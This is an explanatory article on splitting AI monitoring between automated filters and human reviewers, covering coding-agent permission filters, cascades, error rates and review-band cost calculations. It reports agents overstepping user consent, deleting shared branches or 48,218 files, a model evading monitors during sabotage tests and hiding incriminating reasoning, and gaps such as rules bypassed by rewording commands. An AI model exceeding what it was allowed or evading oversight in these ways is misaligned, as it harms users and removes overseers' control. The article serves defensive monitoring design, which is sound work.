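# Dividing decisions between automated filters and human reviewers in AI monitoring

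## What filters and human reviewers each do in AI monitoring

AI monitoring means checking what AI systems write and do, to prevent or undo harm. Companies that run AI systems usually do this in two stages, as social media platforms do with users' posts. First, an automated filter checks every output. The filter may be a list of rules, a trained classifier or another AI model. A human reviewer then decides the cases the filter sends on.

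Coding agents, which are AI models that can run commands on a programmer's computer as well as write text, are a small-scale example of this arrangement. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clear out old build files, and the agent writes a command that deletes a folder and its contents. The command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value appears nowhere in the conversation. In the product's auto mode, a second AI model checks commands like this before they run. This filter blocks the command because it cannot determine what would be deleted. The agent receives the reason, and the programmer gets a notification.

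After the block, the agent may write out the folder's full path and try again. That clears this particular block, and if no other rule applies, the folder is deleted without a person having seen the command. Or the programmer may open a list of recently blocked actions and approve the deletion by hand. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer. By default, a command to delete the programmer's whole home directory goes to the programmer instead of the filter, as a question with a two-minute countdown, and no answer counts as a refusal.

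Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mistake of this kind from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

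### The parts of the system

The monitored party in these cases is the agent, while on a social media platform it is whoever posts. The filter scores each output and treats it differently once the score reaches a threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), for instance, scores an agent's behaviour from 1 to 10 and flags it once a score reaches the threshold. Claude Code's filter returns only yes or no, so its threshold is set by the wording of its instructions, which makes it harder to see and adjust.

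Some systems have two thresholds. The filter allows everything that scores below the lower one and blocks everything that scores above the upper one. Scores in between form the review band, and the filter escalates those cases (sends them to a reviewer). They wait in a queue, which may hold thousands of posts or a single question on a programmer's screen. The useful size of the queue depends on review capacity, the number of cases that reviewers can judge carefully in a given time. Pramod and colleagues treat the threshold as a way to match the queue to that capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a fixed limit on each reviewer's load and, when cases exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing the less important agents or adding reviewers.

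A reviewer's rejection doesn't necessarily stop a command from running or take a post down. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, in which a reviewer can record a rejection but the action can still run, from an effective gate, in which the decision controls whether the action can run.

Most systems also keep a record. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar filter in the coding agent Codex, the software stores up to ten recent denials per conversation. The user can approve one of them for a single retry, which the filter checks and may refuse again. The law can also require records. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes an EU requirement that online services publish data on their moderation at least once a year. However, a list of denials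 doesn't include harmful actions that the filter let through.

### Why the work is split

The most obvious reason to use automated filters is volume. TikTok reported 112 million removals in the EU, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content with no prior human review. TikTok said 97.6% of those automated decisions proved accurate. If so, about 2.5 million were wrong. The accuracy rate also covers only content the filter acted on, so it doesn't measure how many harmful posts stayed up.

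Coding agents produce less material, but each user has to review it alone. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where an agent can do limited damage. The other 720 needed approval, and without a filter each would have interrupted a user. The filter approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

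People also review poorly when they are asked for approval too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests and may face dozens or hundreds a day. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor slip one clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large, although the testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better.

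One reason to keep human reviewers is that they may have context the filter lacks. When Anthropic examined its filter's misses, it found that in most of them the filter had correctly identified the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a codebase), and the filter treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. A user asked to review that action would know what they had meant. Only reviewers who are close to the case have this advantage. A moderator who judges strangers' posts may have no more information about the poster's intentions than the filter.

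The other reason is responsibility, since a filter cannot be fined or dismissed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must answer for moderation decisions. Users have appealed 165 million of these decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong, the 30% is not an estimate of the overall error rate. In Claude Code, a user must accept responsibility for what the agent does before switching off all permission checks.

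One common way to divide the work is therefore by risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* assigns low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar ones to people. The second group may be small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions appeared irreversible, though Claude made those classifications from a limited view of each case. That is still about 8,000 actions, which have to be identified before people can review them.

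### Counting the errors

A filter can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful output that it lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless output that it flags or blocks. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Filter flags | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

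The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that get through, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the filter flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 90 of 288, or about 31%.

Many people find the last number surprising. The filter catches nine harmful outputs in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless output in fifty, yet more than two thirds of what it flags is harmless. The reason is that there are so many harmless outputs to be wrong about. With $b$ for the base rate, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate,

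$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

When harm is rare, most of the outputs a filter flags are false alarms, and precision falls roughly in proportion to the base rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were harmful, the same filter would catch 9 of them and raise about 200 false alarms, so its precision would be about 4%. If half the outputs were harmful, its precision would be about 98%.

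Many tests resemble that last case. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark built to study it. They therefore avoid measures that shift with the base rate, and report how much harm a filter catches with its false alarm rate kept below 10%. That limit would be lenient in live use, where it would allow nearly a thousand false alarms in every 10,000 outputs.

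### Moving the threshold

A filter's scores for harmful and harmless outputs overlap. A command that deletes old logs can look much like one that deletes the only copy of a customer database, and the two may get the same score. Any threshold within the overlap misclassifies some outputs.

Lowering the threshold makes the filter flag more outputs, both harmful and harmless. The filter in the table might then miss only 4 harmful outputs but flag 990 harmless ones, increasing the number of cases for human review from 288 to 1,086. With a higher threshold, it might flag only 20 harmless outputs but miss 30 harmful ones. Which setting is better depends on how serious misses and false alarms are and how many cases the reviewers can handle.

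Real filters show the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. When Anthropic added a slower, more careful check behind the quick one in Claude Code's filter, the false alarm rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of only 52 real cases. OpenAI accepted that an AI model that reviews its engineers' code would find somewhat fewer faults, reasoning that people bypass a check that is slow or noisy. False alarms can therefore lead to misses later, if they cause someone to switch the filter off.

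To reduce both kinds of error at once, the filter has to get better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, and more information can help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's filter with invented cases. Anthropic then gave the filter more facts, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish a false alarm rate with those figures, so part of the drop may have come from the filter simply blocking more.

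### Before the action or after it

Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm, but everyone has to wait for the check. Reviewing it afterwards avoids the wait but relies on someone being able to repair the damage. Claude Code offers both. In one of its modes, the agent edits files freely and the programmer reviews the changes later, which is reasonable where software keeps the earlier versions. Social media platforms can likewise restore a post they removed by mistake, though by then people may no longer want to read it.

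Later review is unsafe for actions that can't be undone. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds while rebuilding a testing environment, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent mistook links for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's stored history beyond recovery, which would normally let a reviewer reverse the changes. The story rests on a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted, but if the timing is right, a person watching the screen would have had less than two minutes to notice.

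When scoring filters, Pramod and colleagues credit one only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. In one of their examples, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 of a conversation, collects the passwords that come back, and sends them to the attacker at message 68. A first flag at message 71 would be correct but earn no credit, because the attacker would already have the passwords.

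A middle course is for a person to watch the work and step in when needed. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active supervision, but an agent with more freedom may also give its user more to correct. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

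### Where the design comes from

The two-stage design is older than AI agents. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed it in aircraft cockpits, automated factories and power plant control rooms, where an alarm alerts an operator who then checks the instruments. Social media platforms later applied it to users' posts, and *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) recalls that many rapidly adopted automated moderation at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Filters for coding agents came later. OpenAI released one for Codex in April 2026, and in August Anthropic began making its own, auto mode, the default in Claude Code. OpenAI says the same actions still need approval in its version, but from an AI model instead of a person.

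Unlike an engine, which cannot justify its own oil pressure, an AI agent can write a justification for its own commands, so Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its filter. Applying the old design to AI therefore raises three questions. The first is what errors result when a filter and a reviewer work together. The second is what happens to reviewers' skill when the filter handles most of the cases. The third is when the monitored AI, the filter and the reviewer can all fail together, whether because they share a blind spot or because some of them cooperate to hide something from the people who rely on the monitoring.

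## How the automated stage scores and sorts outputs

A filter's designers first have to choose what information to give it. Claude Code's filter receives the user's messages, the commands the agent wants to run and a file of standing instructions for the project. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and whatever the agent's tools return, such as the text of files and web pages.

Files and web pages are risky because an attacker can plant instructions in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to obey. The filter never reads the file, so the planted text can't mislead it. The filter can still block the command, because the user never asked for passwords to go to an outside address.

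Under this restriction, if the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the filter can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic tested the alternatives on real overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user allowed. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the filter less accurate. Giving it only the commands produced the fewest misses, but the filter then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

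Claude Code now also gives the filter a few selected facts. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes, the software checks whether there are any and passes the result to the filter, according to Anthropic's documentation. When one agent delegates a task to another, the instruction appears to the second agent as a user's message, so any task looks authorised. The filter therefore checks the task before the handover, while the user's real request is still in the record.

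OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents reads the whole session, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The chain of thought can reveal a harmful plan behind innocent-looking commands, but only if the model writes the plan down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

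### From input to verdict

The simplest filters are rules, which either match an output or don't. Rules are fast and predictable, but they match an output's wording, not its effects. For example, a Claude Code user can require manual approval for commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code to a shared server. If the agent puts an option between "git" and "push", the command still uploads the code but no longer matches the rule, according to Anthropic's configuration guide.

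A trained classifier returns a number. One kind that needs little computation, called a probe, uses the values that an AI model computes internally as it writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It averages over recent tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time) so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a block. The operator sets the threshold for blocking.

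When the filter is itself an AI model, it can work from written criteria. Claude Code's filter applies them in a fixed order:

1. Hard blocks cover actions such as sending private data outside the organisation. Nothing the user says to the agent lifts them.
2. Soft blocks cover destructive actions that a user might have a good reason for, such as a force-push.
3. Listed exceptions lift soft blocks for routine cases.
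4. An explicit request from the user lifts any soft block that remains. "Force-push this branch" is enough, but "clean up the repo" isn't.

Depending on the verdict, the software can then allow the output, block it, escalate it to a person or send it to a stronger filter. It can also attach a warning, as Claude Code does when a web page seems to contain planted instructions. If the filter returns no usable verdict, perhaps because a connection failed, Claude Code blocks the action.

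### Cascades

Checking every output carefully takes a lot of time and compute. A cascade reduces this by first running a filter that uses little compute, then sending only the outputs it flags to a filter that uses more. A flag from the first filter leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first filter can flag borderline outputs too.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers before any AI model is involved in checking them:

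- **Tier 1:** Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with commands the user has approved in advance.
- **Tier 2:** The software allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the programmer can review and reverse them later.
- **Tier 3:** Everything else goes to the filter, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

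The filter cannot correct mistakes made in the first two tiers, and users' own rules are a weak point. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. Most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command run. Auto mode suspends the broad rules but keeps narrow ones, which can still approve a command with a destructive option that the user didn't foresee.

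An AI model gives each action in the third tier a quick check, then a careful one if the quick check flags it. In the quick check, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". In the careful check, it gets the same material with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding. The careful check needs less computation because the computer can reuse most of its work on the shared material.

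Anthropic published results for the quick check alone and for the two together in March 2026:

| Test set | Measure | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful check receives only actions that the quick check has flagged, and it can either uphold or clear each flag. It lowers false alarms by clearing harmless actions, but raises misses when it clears dangerous ones. It can't catch a dangerous action that the quick check allowed, because that action has already run.

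The effect can be written as a pair of equations. Let $m_1$ and $f_1$ be the miss rate and false alarm rate of the quick check. Let $c_d$ be the share of flagged dangerous actions that the careful check clears, and $c_h$ the share of flagged harmless actions that it clears. The rates for both checks together are

$$m = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,c_d \qquad\text{and}\qquad f = f_1\,(1-c_h)$$

Since $c_d$ can't be negative, $m$ can't be lower than $m_1$. Anthropic's figures imply that the careful check cleared about 95% of the harmless actions it received and about 11% of the dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the check would cut the number wrongly blocked from 850 to 40.

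The 11% is much less certain than the 95% because it is based on only 52 actions. A miss rate of 17% means nine misses, and the usual 95% confidence interval for nine out of 52 runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses (three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%), so it may be an average over repeated runs. The rise from 6.6% to 17% is therefore a difference of only five or six misses. The design guarantees that misses can't fall, but the sample is too small to estimate the increase precisely.

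Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be hard for the filter to catch. Anthropic also tuned the quick check on these cases, so the 6.6% is probably better than the result would be on new ones. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the filter blocked 89% of the planted commands, but those were clearly dangerous by design.

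The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from a much larger sample of 10,000 actions, which Anthropic describes as real tool calls. Anthropic doesn't specify whether they include file reads and project edits, which normally skip the filter. If they do, the rate for the shell commands and web requests that the filter judges would be higher than 0.4%.

OpenAI's Auto-review uses a sandbox in place of a quick check, and only requests to go beyond the sandbox reach the AI reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that this reviewer denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions. Anthropic's filter caught 83% of real ones, but the two rates don't show which system is better because the companies used different cases. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model with hidden intentions might cause harm inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

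### What happens after a block

Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a long session. At 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. Claude Code therefore lets the agent carry on after a block and look for a safer way to do the task, so most false alarms lead to one extra attempt.

About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, had at least one block. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the filter is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms, so a filter that is often wrong could produce the same result.

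These rates help explain the rule that returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three actions. A run of three therefore suggests a common cause, either an agent that keeps trying to do something dangerous or a filter that keeps misjudging something harmless. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the filter lacks information about the user's systems. Twenty false alarms in a session are more likely to occur by chance, but they would still take about 5,000 harmless actions on average.

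Once the rule has taken effect, the user's next approval switches auto mode back on. Users can't change either limit. In unattended runs there may be nobody to ask, and in March 2026 Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. Now the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This keeps long jobs from ending over a few false alarms, but it gives a persistent agent more attempts to find a command the filter will allow.

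### What a cascade costs

Anthropic also uses a cascade to stop its chat models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The cost of checking one exchange is

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first filter, $c_2$ is the cost of the second and $e$ is the share of exchanges that the first sends on.

In an early version, the first filter cost about a third as much as the second and passed about 10% of exchanges to it. Together they therefore cost $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times as much as running the second filter on everything. The first filter accounted for about 77% of that, so making the second more efficient would have saved little.

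Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first filter with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it uses values the chat model has already computed. The probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges, which lowers the compute to about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth of the earlier figure, consistent with the eightfold reduction they report. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% on top of the compute needed to run the chat model.

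Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate in a month-long shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic without affecting what users receive. The cascade would have refused 0.05% of all queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe sent on. The earlier cascade, which used more compute, had a slightly lower rate of 0.036%.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate is at most about 0.05%.

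### Monitoring sessions after the fact

Anthropic's cascades act before a command runs or while a chat model is still writing. In March 2026, OpenAI described an internal monitor that reviewed coding agents' sessions afterwards. It covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was then one of OpenAI's most powerful models and closely related to many of the agents it monitored. It graded its findings by severity, and the more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

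The monitor produced about 1,000 escalations from tens of millions of sessions, or fewer than one in 10,000. People can examine that many cases carefully. The 30-minute delay is a bigger problem, since the deletion of 48,218 files described earlier reportedly took less than two minutes. A later review can still limit damage that continues or spreads, and show the company what to fix.

The 99.9% also applied only to coding traffic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that monitoring had not covered every training run or other internal use in which models had tools. OpenAI expanded coverage and rebuilt the monitor as a cascade. Probes now check every token, and anything suspicious goes to AI investigators that use progressively more computing power. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026)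 lists four automated layers before humans respond: probes, a model that reviews the flagged activity, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation.

If the cascade finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert may take up to 30 minutes to arrive, so a harmful action could run for an hour before anyone stops it.

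The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, compared with about 1% for the chat cascade. Much of the difference is probably because the chat cascade looks for a narrow class of dangerous information, whereas OpenAI's investigators have to follow long sequences of actions and look for many kinds of misbehaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools.

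A low escalation count could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, but employees are more likely to notice obvious cases. The chat cascade's refusal rate is ambiguous in the same way, since a filter that never flagged anything would have a refusal rate of zero. Anthropic's tests do measure misses, but on selected or invented cases. None of these figures gives the share of harmful outputs that get through in ordinary use, or how often reviewers decide escalated cases correctly.

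## Choosing which outputs go to a person

When a filter gives each output a probability of harm, its operator has to choose the upper and lower thresholds of the review band, the range in which outputs go to a person. An operator who can roughly estimate how bad each possible mistake would be can calculate both thresholds.

### Costs and the review band

Suppose an output has a probability $p$ of being harmful. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss, $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless output and $r$ the cost of a review. Reviewers make mistakes as well, so let $s$ be the share of harmful cases that the reviewer catches and $f$ the share of harmless cases that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Each treatment then has an expected cost:

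| Treatment | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | $pM$ |
| Block | $(1-p)B$ |
| Escalate | $r + p(1-s)M + (1-p)fB$ |

The last line adds the price of the review to the cost of the reviewer's own misses and false alarms. Escalating is cheaper than allowing when $r + p(1-s)M + (1-p)fB < pM$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives the lower threshold:

$$p > \frac{r+fB}{sM+fB}$$

The same steps with $(1-p)B$ on the right-hand side give the upper one:

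$$p < \frac{(1-f)B-r}{(1-f)B+(1-s)M}$$

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so one review can serve as the unit, with $r=1$. Suppose a miss costs as much as 1,000 reviews and a wrong block as much as 20. The band then depends heavily on the reviewer:

| Reviewer | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases rejected | Escalate when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.1% to 95% |
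| Careful | 80% | 2% | 0.2% to 8.5% |
| Inattentive | 13.6% | 2% | 1.0% to 2.1% |

Anthropic's paid testers stopped the planted command 13.6% of the time. A reviewer who sees only escalated cases may well do better than a tester who met one bad command in the middle of other work. But if reviewers do no better than the testers did, almost no outputs are worth sending to them.

The upper threshold changes the most, falling from 95% to 8.5% when the reviewer starts to miss one in five harmful outputs. If an output has a 50% chance of being harmful, blocking it leads to an average loss of 10, because half of such outputs are harmless. Sending it to the careful reviewer leads to an average loss of about 101, nearly all of it from harmful outputs that the reviewer misses.

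A review saves the most where allowing and blocking cost the same, at $p = B/(M+B)$, which is about 2% here. The saving at that point is

$$(s-f)\,\frac{MB}{M+B} - r$$

or about 14.3 with the careful reviewer and 1.3 with the inattentive one. If this number is negative, the band is empty and the filter should decide everything alone.

A review can never be worth more than the cost of a wrong block, however serious the harm, because $MB/(M+B)$ is always smaller than $B$. If the cost of a miss rises tenfold, to 10,000, the careful reviewer's band drops to between 0.02% and 0.9%, and the filter should block most of what it used to escalate. If the cost of a wrong block also rises tenfold, the band widens again, to between 0.06% and 8.9%.

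The common advice to give people the high-impact decisions is sound when stopping the action would also do real damage, as with an urgent repair to a live database. In Claude Code, there is less reason to ask the user because a wrong block often means only one extra attempt by the agent.

The calculation needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about 2% of the outputs the filter rates as 2% likely to be harmful are in fact harmful. It also treats $s$ and $f$ as fixed, although a tired reviewer catches fewer harmful outputs. The cost of a miss is probably the hardest number to estimate, and an error in it moves both thresholds nearly in proportion.

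### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Letting a machine decline to decide is a much older idea than AI monitoring. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), by C. K. Chow, derived the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states Chow's rule, each rejection carries a fixed penalty, and the system should reject a case when the expected penalty for its best guess is higher.

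For the perfect reviewer in the table above, $s=1$ and $f=0$, so the thresholds become $r/M$ and $1-r/B$, exactly as in Chow's rule. Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for handing over a case and has no separate term for mistakes by whoever takes it over. In monitoring, those mistakes can cause losses far larger than the cost of the review.

Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Its tests used remote-sensing images, but the same problem applies to AI monitoring. If a filter overestimates the risk of deletions and underestimates the risk of data leaks, a single pair of thresholds will send people too many deletions and too few data leaks.

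In later research on *learning to defer*, the system estimates how well the reviewer would do on each case instead of applying a fixed penalty for handing it over. It learns to do this from past cases that include both the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. It may keep a doubtful case if the reviewer would probably get it wrong too, or hand over a case the filter scored with confidence if people tend to be right about cases of that kind. These records are expensive to collect, and they go out of date when the reviewers or the filter change.

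### When reviewers are scarce

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer. At that ratio, the wages paid for a review matter less than what else the reviewer could have looked at. The full cost of a review is $r$ plus the value of the review it displaces or delays.

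A higher effective price per review narrows the band from both sides. If the price rises from 1 to 10, the careful reviewer's band shrinks from 0.2%–8.5% to 1.3%–4.4%, and the band disappears at a price of about 15.3.

The burden of human review also changes from hour to hour. A fixed band can flood the queue when many doubtful posts arrive together and leave reviewers with little to do when few arrive. Lykouris and Weng therefore built a model in which the decision to escalate depends on the queue.

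In one model of content moderation, posts arrive one at a time, and the filter can tell only what type each post is, such as one containing a particular sensitive word. Each post is provisionally kept or removed. If that decision is wrong, the loss grows for as long as people would be viewing the post. Only a reviewer can find out whether an individual post is harmful, and the number of reviewers on duty varies.

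For each new post, the algorithm estimates the loss that a review could avoid over the post's lifetime. It adds the post to the review queue only if a weighted version of that loss is larger than the number of posts of the same type already waiting, a proxy for the delay that another post would cause. When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm takes the next post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how long posts of that type take to review.

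Lykouris and Weng compared each policy with an idealised benchmark that has the same review capacity. Relying on the filter alone, or on people alone, can fall short of the benchmark by an amount that grows in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view. Under their rule, the shortfall grows at most with the square root of that time, so quadrupling the time doubles the bound. In simulations, their rule also did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue.

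The model assumes that reviewers are always right, which makes every review look more valuable than it is. An operator could correct for this by counting only the share of the loss that the reviewers are likely to prevent, but would then have to measure that share.

In Lykouris and Weng's model, reviewers' decisions become the filter's training data, so a filter that never escalates a type of post gets no labels to correct its mistakes on that type. They therefore let the algorithm escalate some posts mainly to get a label, but allow at most one such post in the queue at a time to protect review capacity.

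For coding agents, Jarmak recommends choosing a threshold and then converting its error rates into an expected number of cases for review. At a 1% false alarm rate, a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 needless reviews. Operators need this count as well as the percentage to decide how many reviewers the system requires.

### The riskiest cases or the most uncertain ones

When reviewers can't check every output, they can take those with the highest scores or those with the least certain classifications. The better choice depends on what happens to outputs that nobody reviews.

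Some filters can only raise a flag. A monitor that reads sessions after they end, as OpenAI's internal one did in March 2026, cannot block anything, so the alternative to a review is to let the matter pass. The saving from each review then rises steadily with the chance of harm, and reviewers should start with the riskiest cases. If the filter can also block, the riskiest cases don't need a person. With the careful reviewer and the costs used above, the savings are:

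| Chance of harm | Saving per review if the filter can only allow | Saving per review if it can also block |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2% | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| 10% | 78.6 | −3.4 |
| 50% | 398.8 | −91.2 |

Once a monitoring system can block outputs, it should change which ones it sends to reviewers. If it keeps sending the highest-scoring outputs, reviewers will spend their time on cases the filter would have blocked, and they will release some harmful ones.

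In machine learning, "most uncertain" usually means a probability near 50%, but the outputs most worth reviewing here have about a 2% chance of harm. These are the same outputs only when missing a harmful output is as bad as blocking a harmless one.

The average harm for a type of case can also be misleading. Suppose half the posts of one type are slightly harmful, with a loss of 1 if they stay up, and half are slightly valuable, with a loss of 1 if they come down. The type looks borderline on average, yet the best automatic decision loses only 0.5 per post. In another type, removing the post would lose 10 in 98% of cases, and keeping it would lose 200 in the other 2%. Keeping these posts is clearly better on average but still loses 4 per post, so reviewing one is worth eight times as much as reviewing a post of the first type. Lykouris and Weng make this point against fixed thresholds on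 average harm, which would send the first type to reviewers and not the second.

Jarmak lists other factors that could determine whether an action is escalated, including whether it is reversible, how unfamiliar it is, whether monitors disagree and whether a qualified person is available. A single risk score can hide these factors, so Jarmak would show them to the reviewer separately. Jarmak also cites a test on covert misbehaviour by AI agents in which having people review only the cases a monitor had flagged worked better than having them review everything.

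### Whether low confidence finds the cases where people help

Sending uncertain cases to people works only if people judge them better than the filter does. Three recent experiments tested this, and the results get less encouraging as the AI improves or the tasks become more varied.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind. An AI checker used a search engine to judge 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. The checker ran 50 times on each sentence, and the majority verdict became its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. Paid raters without special training checked the same sentences.

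The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the raters' majority vote was right on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues then used the raters' verdicts only for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The raters were more accurate than the AI on those sentences, at 71.3% to 60.5%, so a modest amount of human work raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Operators should expect a smaller gain than Jain and colleagues reported, for two reasons. The 62% threshold was chosen for its performance on the same sentences used to report the result, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. Each human verdict was also a vote based on about five or six ratings, so 280 escalated sentences required roughly 1,500 ratings.

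Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when raters could see the web searches and quotations that the AI had collected. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict didn't help, because raters then tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Practice may explain part of the rise to 91.3%, since the unaided ratings came from an earlier round. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided people had improved enough to bring the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing practised raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. $s$ and $f$ therefore need to be re-estimated as reviewers gain experience.

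*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured where the thresholds should lie. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. For each statement, they saw a calibrated probability that it was true, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the best models available.

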